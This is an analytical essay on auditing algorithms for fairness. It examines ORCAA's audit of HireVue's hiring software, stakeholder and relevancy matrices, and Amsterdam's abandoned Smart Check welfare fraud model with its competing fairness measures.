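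The audit led to at least one change in how the software treats applicants. HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. This happened more often to some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. But ORCAA does not report whether the affected applicants did better with the algorithm than with a human reviewer, which is presumably what they care about most.

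HireVue's best-known change, which began before the audit, was to stop building facial movements into new models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 about the company's analysis of video interviews. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) quotes the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, as saying that nonverbal data usually added only about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said the gain was not worth the concern that using the data caused. The applicants' interest prevailed here, but the company gave up very little predictive power.

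### How HireVue publicised the audit

HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release that January, quoting the conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised and calling the audited product "a representative use case". ORCAA, however, had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had asked for a challenging case because it expected to learn more from a hard one. ORCAA had also stated that it had not comprehensively audited HireVue's algorithms, and that it had relied on HireVue's account of which improvements the company had made.

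Zuloaga defended the company in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). She said HireVue had been open to a broader audit, but ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, and the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. She also said ORCAA had interviewed job candidates, although its report lists only organisations representing them. O'Neil told The Markup she could not comment on the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but said HireVue had turned it into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

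VentureBeat found that readers at first had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. By April 2022, anyone could download it from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew (2022).

The most detailed criticism is in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. It objects that ORCAA read HireVue's documents but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. Brookings contrasts this with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University, who examined seven models using Pymetrics' source code and data and kept the right to publish. The researchers also received their funding before delivering the results, whereas ORCAA depended on clients for its income. Brookings suggests that if the profession had clear standards, ORCAA's work might count as a case study or review instead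 of an audit.

Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA's approach was about how the algorithm affects stakeholders. This describes the method fairly but does not fully answer Brookings' objection. If applicants fear that the software marks down certain accents, somebody has to find out whether it does. O'Neil's own account of the Ethical Matrix includes measuring stakeholders' concerns, but in this audit HireVue did most of the measuring itself and was still studying accents when ORCAA finished its report.

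Kahn was more favourable, calling HireVue a pioneer and pointing out that the alternative to such software is the often arbitrary judgement of human interviewers. Brookings also accepts that human hiring is not a reliable benchmark, citing an analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years.

### The relevancy matrix

The Ethical Matrix combines facts and values in a single colour. A red cell could mean that the software performs badly, that the group cares a great deal, or both. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, propose an instrument that separates the two. They define an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, and of the features or situations that cause it.

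After describing the setting, the auditor lists the stakeholders and their interests. The auditor then scores the algorithm on up to 13 metrics, including societal bias, accuracy, explainability, potential for abuse and data security. The scores describe the whole system, including how people use its output, and should depend as little as possible on whose interests are at stake. Lastly, the auditor rates how relevant each metric is to each interest, based on how much a poor score on the metric would threaten that interest. These ratings form the relevancy matrix.

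Brown and colleagues illustrate this with fictitious software that grades students' essays. They consider two interests of the students and two metrics:

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | low | high |
| Non-discrimination | high | medium |

Biased grades hardly threaten a student's privacy, but secrecy about what happens to her essays threatens it a great deal. Secrecy also matters somewhat for discrimination, because the company might use students' essays to update the software and make an existing bias worse.

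Each result pairs a metric's score with the metric's relevance to an interest. A poor score on a highly relevant metric, written (low, high), is a finding. A regulator would look for findings among the interests it has legal authority to protect. A company managing its risks would need a detailed explanation of each finding, and a member of the public might take a finding as a reason to reject or protest against the software.

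### How the verdict can change

An invented example shows how much an audit depends on the auditor's choices. Suppose the auditor adds a third metric, explainability, and scores the essay software on each metric from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), where 1 and 2 count as low. The software gets 4 for societal bias, meaning it shows little bias, and 4 for transparency about data, but 1 for explainability because nobody can tell why an essay received its grade.

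| Interest | Societal bias (4) | Data transparency (4) | Explainability (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: privacy | low | high | low |
| Student: non-discrimination | high | medium | medium |
| Teacher: justifying grades to parents | low | low | high |

If the auditor lists only the two student interests, the audit produces no findings, because the one poor score is not highly relevant to either of them. Adding the teacher produces a finding for the same software, because a teacher cannot justify a grade that nobody can explain.

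The auditor could also reach a finding without the teacher. A student who cannot learn why she got a low grade will struggle to show that it was discriminatory. An auditor persuaded by this argument would raise the relevance of explainability to non-discrimination from medium to high, which would again produce a finding against the software. Brown and colleagues want a written justification for every rating, which would at least let critics dispute the reasoning.

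Under the (low, high) rule, adding a stakeholder can create a finding but can never remove one. This is a real advantage over averaging. Suppose a school wants a single number instead, so the auditor gives low, medium and high relevance the weights 1, 2 and 3 and computes, over all the cells:

overall score = sum of (metric score × relevance) / sum of relevance

The school sets the pass mark at 3. With the two student interests, the software scores 39/12, or 3.25, and passes. Adding the teacher lowers the score to 50/17, or about 2.94, and the software fails. Suppose the auditor then adds the software company, whose reputation would suffer badly from a scandal about bias or data but hardly at all from unexplained grades (high, high, low). The score rises to 75/24, or about 3.13, and the software passes again, although nothing has improved for the teacher, because her row now counts for less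 of the score.

### Rights among the interests

O'Neil writes that no universal checklist exists for the safety of all AI systems, because different uses harm people in different ways. A moral realist can accept that reason, so rejecting a universal checklist does not require relativism.

These auditors list rights as well as interests, and they think a right can exist even where the local culture does not recognise it. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, draws on four years of work for clients and lists violations of moral rights "whether or not they are enshrined in law" among the possible harms. An auditor using this approach could find that software violates applicants' privacy even in a country where most people see nothing wrong with it.

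It is less clear what happens when a right conflicts with a large benefit. Hasan and colleagues say that significant improvements in patient care could justify some modest invasions of privacy. Most people would probably agree, but the word "modest" does a lot of work, and the matrix does not define it. Brown and colleagues include the violation of legal rights as a metric, while admitting that it does not fit neatly into their framework, because an auditor cannot score it without already thinking about stakeholders. (Castro's bi-level matrix, a later proposal, separates fixed requirements from local judgements.)

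### Who counts as a stakeholder?

Brown and colleagues count anyone the algorithm could affect as a stakeholder. For the essay software, that includes students, parents, teachers, the school, the company, the regulator and society at large. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025) describes a narrower definition used by public services in British-style political systems, where a stakeholder is anyone with a "recognisable relevant interest" in a decision. The difference matters for people whose interest nobody has yet recognised, such as the brother in the background of the exam video.

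An obvious objection to the broad definition is that the list of stakeholders never ends. Hasan and colleagues respond by first collecting possible harms as widely as they can, and only then dropping those that are trivial or very unlikely. They also use the harms they find to revise the list of stakeholders, and the stakeholders to find more harms. For example, if tests show that a self-driving car is bad at recognising small bodies, the auditor learns that children need to be listed separately. This seems sensible, although it still relies on the auditor running the right tests.

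A harder problem is that some harms don't show up in any single use case. Fortune reports that researchers asked Pymetrics to run its models on 1,000 applicants for every applicable position. No applicant was rejected for every position, but an applicant would have to apply for at least 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An auditor who examines one employer's use of the software would see only one of an applicant's rejections.

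Such an applicant may also struggle to find anyone responsible. HireVue's *HV 2025 AI Explainability Statement* (2025) directs candidates who want to challenge a decision to the employer, because the employer configures the platform and makes the final choice. That is reasonable for a single decision, but no employer can answer for the others' decisions. An auditor could add a row for people who apply to many companies, but would need data from all of them to fill it in.

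O'Neil acknowledges a related limit in *Auditing as policy*. She thinks that her method works fairly well for a hiring algorithm but that nobody can comprehensively audit something as broad as ChatGPT. She recommends picking the most serious combinations of stakeholder and harm, such as teenagers and eating disorders on social media, and dealing with them one at a time.

### May the auditor guess?

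Interviews take time, but Hasan and colleagues found that interviews with job applicants can reveal concerns that are not obvious to anyone else. Even an experienced auditor who tries to predict what applicants would say may miss some of these. Hasan and colleagues start from academic research and news reports, then talk to people. In MIT Sloan Management Review, O'Neil and her co-authors sketch a matrix from imagined concerns, but they label it a thought experiment and say that a real matrix would require interviews with representatives of each group.

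A survey suggests that guessing what stakeholders value is risky. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers, and 175 people who work on AI. After removing inattentive respondents, they analysed the answers of 516, 607 and 140 people. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in particular settings (such as a clinic predicting disease or a bank deciding on loans), and chose between conflicting values.

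In the census-matched group, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. They also rated values as less important on average, especially privacy, safety and performance. An AI practitioner who filled in a matrix by intuition might therefore give too little weight to what most Americans worry about.

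Some of the gap reflects who works in AI. Among the practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched group, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups rated fairness. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important, and they made up a smaller share of the practitioners (40% and 2.2%) than of the census-matched group (52% and 15%).

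The practitioner results deserve some caution because the sample is small and 156 of the original 175 respondents answered an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in AI ethics. When respondents had to choose between fairness and performance, the difference between practitioners and the public was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for politics and other characteristics.

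The survey also found that people who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, although they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. Many auditors would guess that victims of discrimination always want fairness first, and they would be wrong about many of them.

But interviews cannot replace the auditor's judgement. Applicants cannot object to an error rate that nobody has told them about, and Jakesch and colleagues warn that what people prioritise does not settle what they ought to prioritise. A good auditor will therefore add some interests that no interviewee mentioned, but it would be misleading to present them as what stakeholders said.

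Speaking to representatives is a compromise, and how well it works depends on who they are. Before the audit, Integrate Advisors had reviewed HireVue's interview questions for wording that neuro-atypical applicants might misunderstand. That probably made its advice better informed, but it also meant the organisation was commenting on a product it had helped to improve. The applicants had not chosen any of the three organisations to speak for them.

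### A company's profit and an applicant's chance

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. Human screeners would wrongly reject 50 qualified applicants. Software would wrongly reject 60 but save the company $20,000. If the auditor counts each wrongful rejection as a $1,000 loss, the ten extra rejections cost $10,000 and the software looks worthwhile. At $3,000 each, they cost $30,000, which is more than the software saves. Neither matrix contains a price for a wrongful rejection, and the applicant and the company would suggest very different ones.

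Hasan and colleagues partly answer this by multiplying the size of each harm by its likelihood, and doing the same for the closest alternative without AI. If the software had wrongly rejected only 40 people, profit would not conflict with reducing the total number of mistakes. But they add that the distribution of mistakes matters too. If most of those 40 people belonged to one ethnic group, the harm would be significant even though the total had fallen.

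They also give a reason to look at affected people first. The risks to applicants are usually the largest and most direct, and the company's risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, largely follow from harm to applicants. This is often true, but it does not help when the company gains because the applicant loses.

One could argue instead that, in principle, a company's profit should count for less than an applicant's chance at the job. The company chose to sell or buy the software and can pursue profit in other ways, whereas the applicant must take the test or give up on the job. This argument seems strong when applicants have no alternative, but it is weaker against a small employer that cannot read every application and might otherwise hire through friends.

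Another response is to have the parties negotiate. Yurrita and colleagues' *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) arranges values in a circle to show the tensions between them, and proposes that stakeholders with different standpoints work through them together. This would be fairer than leaving the trade-offs to the auditor, provided that the weaker parties are in a position to refuse.

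### Should power count?

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed an influential theory of which stakeholders managers pay attention to. They identified three attributes: the stakeholder's power to influence the company, the legitimacy of its claim, and the claim's urgency. The more of these a stakeholder has, the more salient it is, meaning that managers give its claims higher priority. A large client with a complaint about HireVue's software would have all three, while a rejected applicant may have a legitimate and urgent claim but almost no power.

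This is plausible as a description of how managers behave, but it would be a perverse rule for auditors. The people most exposed to a system would count for less because they cannot resist it. O'Neil takes the opposite view of power and, according to DataIQ, said that auditors have to make sure the matrix is done for people who "don't have a seat at the table". Hasan and colleagues also want auditors to record differences in power as a sign of who is vulnerable.

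Power affects what happens after the audit. Hasan and colleagues warn that the assessment may have no effect without serious commitment from the client. An auditor may reasonably recommend the change that a company is most likely to make, but this judgement is tactical and should not affect whether the auditor reports a harm.

The HireVue audit shows how easily the two can mix. The organisations representing applicants gave interviews, but ORCAA discussed the completed grid with HireVue to decide which concerns were most pressing. ORCAA and HireVue looked for concerns that would threaten the algorithm or be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. HireVue could act on its own dealbreakers by refusing to make a change, while the applicants' representatives had no comparable power.

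O'Neil later advised regulators to give the job of listing possible harms to an ethical review board that represents many stakeholders. That would give affected people more influence over what auditors look for. But it would not necessarily let them stop a system they want scrapped, as Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, found. Someone must still decide whether a project should end because one group finds it unacceptable.

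## When affected people reject the system: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In March 2022, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city of Amsterdam to abandon an algorithm for screening benefit applications. The city instead altered the algorithm, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and gave it up that November. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of welfare and employment systems in use. Amsterdam, however, gave journalists several versions of its model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals.

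### What the city wanted

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". His account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

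In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid must return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as a higher priority than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

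Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets people see how it reaches a score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public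 list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, explains that one employee then had to confirm that the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university laboratory that the city consulted, warned that past cases contain biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The city admitted that deciding which past cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

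### The advisers approve and the council refuses

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project. Officials also carried out several impact assessments, including one on human rights.

The Participation Council, which advised the city on work and income, opposed Smart Check. It had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and people from organisations that represent them. City employees presented the system to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled wanting to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council was still not persuaded after two further meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that using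 the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on Openresearch.amsterdam, sets out the objections in more detail. The council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought that, to find a small number of irregularities, the city was intruding on applicants' privacy more than it needed to. And it objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

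The development team responded by removing age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and by using fewer variables overall. It also took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly. These changes addressed much of the complaint about discrimination but did little about the one about privacy, since Smart Check would still profile every applicant. On democratic control, the city submitted Smart Check to the public register in spring 2023, but members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought they were "being informed" rather than asked to decide. The city used the Participation Council's letter to improve the project, although the Participation Council had wanted it to end.

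### What the first test found

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged to check whether the flags were justified, and their findings did not affect the applicants. The model was biased. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

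"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things, however, and they do not always agree. Lighthouse Reports published four figures for the first model:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | flagged / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
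| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / blameless | 25.86% | 43.88% |

"Blameless" here means the application needed no investigation. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

Among 1,000 applicants from each group, the model would flag 346 of the Dutch, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of the non-Dutch, 177 of them wrongly. About 530 of the Dutch applicants and about 403 of the non-Dutch would be blameless. The chance of being flagged is therefore 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant (137 in 530) and 44% for a blameless non-Dutch applicant (177 in 403).

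One identity connects all four measures. If *p* is the share of a group that truly needs investigating, then:

false positive share = flagged share × false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Both products equal the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. For Dutch applicants, 0.3458 × 0.3960 gives the published 13.7%. Dividing 0.1370 by the false positive rate of 0.2586 gives a 1 − *p* of about 0.53, so *p* is about 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives a *p* of about 60%.

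The city decided to equalise the false positive share. If it fully succeeded and brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70%, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 0.1370 / 0.403, or about 34%, while the Dutch rate would still be about 26%. The model would pass the city's test, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a blameless Dutch applicant.

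If the city instead equalised the false positive rate at 25.86%, the false positive share would fall to about 10.4% for non-Dutch applicants and would be higher for Dutch applicants, at 13.7%. As long as *p* differs between the groups, the city cannot equalise both measures unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

A city can make a bad model less unfair by several measures at once, even though the arithmetic rules out perfect equality on all of them. Cutting the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 would narrow the gaps in both the false positive rate and the false positive share. A perfectly accurate model would narrow all four gaps, though it would still flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other. Lighthouse's comparison to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, therefore seems too strong.

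The values of *p* also deserve some suspicion. They are far higher than the share of beneficiaries whom caseworkers normally flagged, roughly 7%, and they depend on human judgements about who needed investigating. Of the 530 non-Dutch applicants whom the model flags in the example, investigators judge that about 354 needed investigating. If they were wrong about 40 of those, the model would have wrongly flagged 217 people instead of 177, and the true false positive share would be 21.7%. A fairness test that relies on investigators' verdicts cannot detect a bias that the investigators and the model share.

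### Whose interest each measure serves

An honest applicant mainly wants to know how likely she is to be investigated despite having done nothing wrong, which the false positive rate measures.

The false discovery rate is more useful to investigators, because it reflects how much of their time goes to wrong flags. The city rejected it as a measure of efficiency that neglects the effect on vulnerable groups. This is a little unfair, since people under suspicion also have an interest in flags being equally reliable for every group. If investigators learn that flags on one group are usually right, they may start to treat everyone in that group as guilty.

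The share of each group that the model flags matters to people who do not want their group singled out, including those who have made an honest mistake on a form and would find a home visit just as frightening. HireVue compared groups this way when it applied the 80% rule of thumb to pass rates, and New York City requires a similar ratio for hiring software but sets no minimum. Smart Check's first model would have failed the 80% rule, since it left 65.4% of Dutch applicants unflagged but only 47.0% of non-Dutch applicants, a ratio of about 0.72.

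The false positive share measures the burden of wrongful investigations on each group as a whole. After considering the harm that such investigations do, the city chose this measure to spread that harm evenly. It is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to investigate only the people it flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people were blameless.

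But the measure is hard to justify to a blameless non-Dutch applicant. With equal false positive shares, her risk of investigation is 34% instead of 26% because more of the other non-Dutch applicants had something wrong with their applications, which she can't control. If the purpose is to protect innocent people from investigation, as the city said, the false positive rate seems to be the better measure.

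The city's *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022) tells developers to consider which groups a system might harm and then choose a definition of fairness using a "fairness tree", a flowchart of questions. Data scientists working on another of the city's models wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam that the tree led them to compare groups' errors, because investigations burden people. By contrast, *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for bias audits, recommends checking both the false discovery rate and the false positive rate when a system's interventions are punitive. A flowchart can make developers give reasons for their choice, but they still decide how to answer its questions.

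The Participation Council had heard about the team's bias analysis in late 2021, but it stopped working with the city before the May 2022 test. The people with the most to lose therefore had no part in deciding what to do about these numbers. Their choice to withdraw is understandable, because helping to select a fairness measure would have implied that some version of the model was acceptable.

### Reweighting the data

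The developers knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct its bias against migrants. They corrected it by changing how much weight each training case carried. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite for applicants who had not needed investigation.

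As a simplified example, suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers multiply the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83, so that each counts as 50. They also weight the applicants who did not need investigation so that they count as 50 in each group. In the weighted data, half of each group needed investigation, so the model gains less by relying on features that correlate with nationality.

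After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Yet the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. So had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups the model had already treated differently before the reweighting. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

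Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, wrote to officials that equal treatment of large groups can conceal unequal treatment of smaller ones. Suppose a model assesses 100 people in each of four groups and wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. Dutch people and migrants then have the same false positive share, 15%, and so do men and women. But migrant women are twice as likely as Dutch women to be wrongly investigated. De Zwart argued that the city could check for this combination, but would then have to worry about even smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes.

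This objection applies to any way of choosing whom to investigate, since a caseworker may also be harsher on migrant women in one neighbourhood. De Zwart's deeper complaint, which no bias test could resolve, was that the city should not use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next.

### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials set March 2023 as the starting date. The Algorithm Register has it running from April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The pilot began with a limited set of applicants, and Lighthouse may be counting only the months when the model checked every incoming application.

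The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Its bias had reversed since the first test. Now it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that needed attention.

Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many applications because the threshold was set too low. Over half of the applications in the training data had needed investigation, compared with a small minority in practice, so the model overestimated how many would need it. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

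Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. The published accounts do not say how many women the model wrongly flagged, but suppose that half the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of those women. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 women and about 66 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated the sexes identically. This would fit the account on Openresearch.amsterdam, which describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The same account is more favorable about performance, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse's analysis is more detailed and comes from outside the project, which are reasons to give it more weight. However, Lighthouse relied on city staff to run the tests, and they could not fully reproduce their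 own earlier results.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the elected city council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to the autumn of 2024. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

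### The caseworkers' own bias

Amsterdam dropped the model because of its bias and went back to having caseworkers screen applications. The city had tested the caseworkers in 2022, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model treated the same groups worse in the pilot.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, struggled to accept this. He pointed out that it was also a choice to return to the old process, which "in itself has characteristics like bias". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why anyone should hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet did not dispute that the existing process discriminated, telling the journalists, "But we have always said that."

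Berkers and Chen are right that an assessor should compare a system with whatever it would replace. A verdict of "biased" tells a city little if every available option is biased. Unfortunately the pilot was poorly suited to this comparison. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during those months, so the city could no longer set the two side by side. (The Pulitzer Center's account has a human reviewing the same applications.)

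There are still reasons to hold an algorithm to a higher standard than a caseworker. A flawed model applies the same flaw to every applicant in the city, whereas a different caseworker may see an application more favourably. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. On the other hand, a model leaves a much fuller record for outsiders to test than a caseworker's hunch does.

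Human bias can also spread through an organisation. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis of 1,682 case files at the UWV, another Dutch benefits agency. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines, about 3.6 times as many per person as everyone else. Like Smart Check's flagged share, this figure alone doesn't establish how many of the fines were wrong. But staff described racist remarks in the fraud unit, and a 2015 work instruction listed country of origin as a possible sign of risk. The agency says nobody ever used that criterion.

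By June 2025, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. The city government conceded in a letter to the city council that it could not prevent bias, because every human being has some (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780*). It pointed out that a second person checks each decision, and it planned to carry out random checks as well as those prompted by suspicion.

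Random checks have merit because investigators who look only at people who seem suspicious never learn how many errors they would have found among the rest, and their results can appear to confirm a prejudice. A random sample would give the city an estimate of *p* for each group that does not depend on whom caseworkers suspect. The city would have to investigate some people it had no reason to suspect, but this burden would fall on every group alike.

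### When a stakeholder makes a universal claim

An auditor using O'Neil's Ethical Matrix might record the Participation Council's letter as a row of red cells, showing that welfare recipients had serious concerns about bias and privacy. This would be accurate but would leave out the council's claim that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. If that claim is true, it would be just as true if every member of the council had liked Smart Check, and a similar system in Rotterdam would be open to the same complaint. Van der Vliet's question about advantage and disadvantage, by contrast, concerned her own interests, and the city could have tried to answer it with shorter waiting times or fewer home visits.

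A verdict that comes from stakeholders can still appeal to a universal standard, as the council's did. Stakeholders are the best authority on whether they want a system, but they may be mistaken when they say it violates their rights, so an assessor has to examine their argument for that claim.

The council's argument had a precedent. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, no earlier case anywhere had used human rights to stop a digital welfare system. The ruling shows that judges can take such an objection seriously, though it does not settle whether a system with a different design is lawful.

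Proportionality is harder to judge, partly because both sides appealed to it. The city argued in the register that Smart Check was more proportionate than caseworkers because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The council thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data to catch the 3% who commit fraud. Both could be right, because the city was comparing the model with the existing screening, while the council seems to have been comparing it with no profiling at all.

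The council's figure of 3% probably understates the potential benefit of Smart Check, because the model was meant to find honest errors as well as fraud, and errors can also put people into debt. But if Lighthouse is right that the model barely improved on caseworkers, it offered little benefit to weigh against the intrusion, and the council's conclusion still holds.

Others now make the same demand of every government. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation wants to ban risk-profiling algorithms in the public sector, and that there is strikingly little evidence that they work. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises government ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions, including a requirement not to use characteristics such as gender. Both organisations care about discrimination, so people who agree to speak of rights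 can still disagree about what those rights require.

### Should affected people have a veto?

If the Participation Council had been able to stop Smart Check in 2022, the city would have saved a good deal of money, and no real applicant would have gone through the pilot. But the project's failure is weak evidence that affected people should have a veto, because the council would also have stopped a good model, and nobody could be sure in March 2022 whether Smart Check was one.

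A better argument is that welfare applicants bear the risk and cannot go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes an employer's hiring software can apply to another company, but someone who needs welfare in Amsterdam can only apply to the city. We normally think people should not have to take part in risky experiments without their consent, even if others would benefit. Chen said that finding a solution takes trial and error, and added, "You have to pay that cost." In the pilot, however, the applicants would have suffered the consequences of the errors. The 2022 test shows that a city can learn a lot from trials in which mistakes do not affect applicants.

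De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system and that members feared another scandal. He may be right that no version would have satisfied them, but one would expect that of people who object to profiling in principle, and it does not show that their objection is wrong. Their fear was also fairly reasonable after the childcare scandal.

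Berkers' point about caseworkers is more troublesome for a veto. Blocking a new system keeps the old one in place, however bad it is. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 50 in every 1,000 applicants and a new model would reduce this to 40. A veto would then leave ten more people per 1,000 wrongly investigated. They are affected people too, although none of them could know that the model would have spared them. To be consistent, the council would also need a veto over the caseworkers' methods, but the city could not stop checking applications if the council vetoed both.

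Consent to an experiment normally belongs to each person, but a council veto would have let some 15 people refuse on behalf of a group that numbered around 35,000 by the end of 2024. Some of those 35,000 may have preferred an algorithm to a caseworker who disliked them. The council's members knew far more about living on welfare than the officials did, which is an excellent reason to listen to them, but that knowledge did not give them the authority to decide for everyone else in the group.

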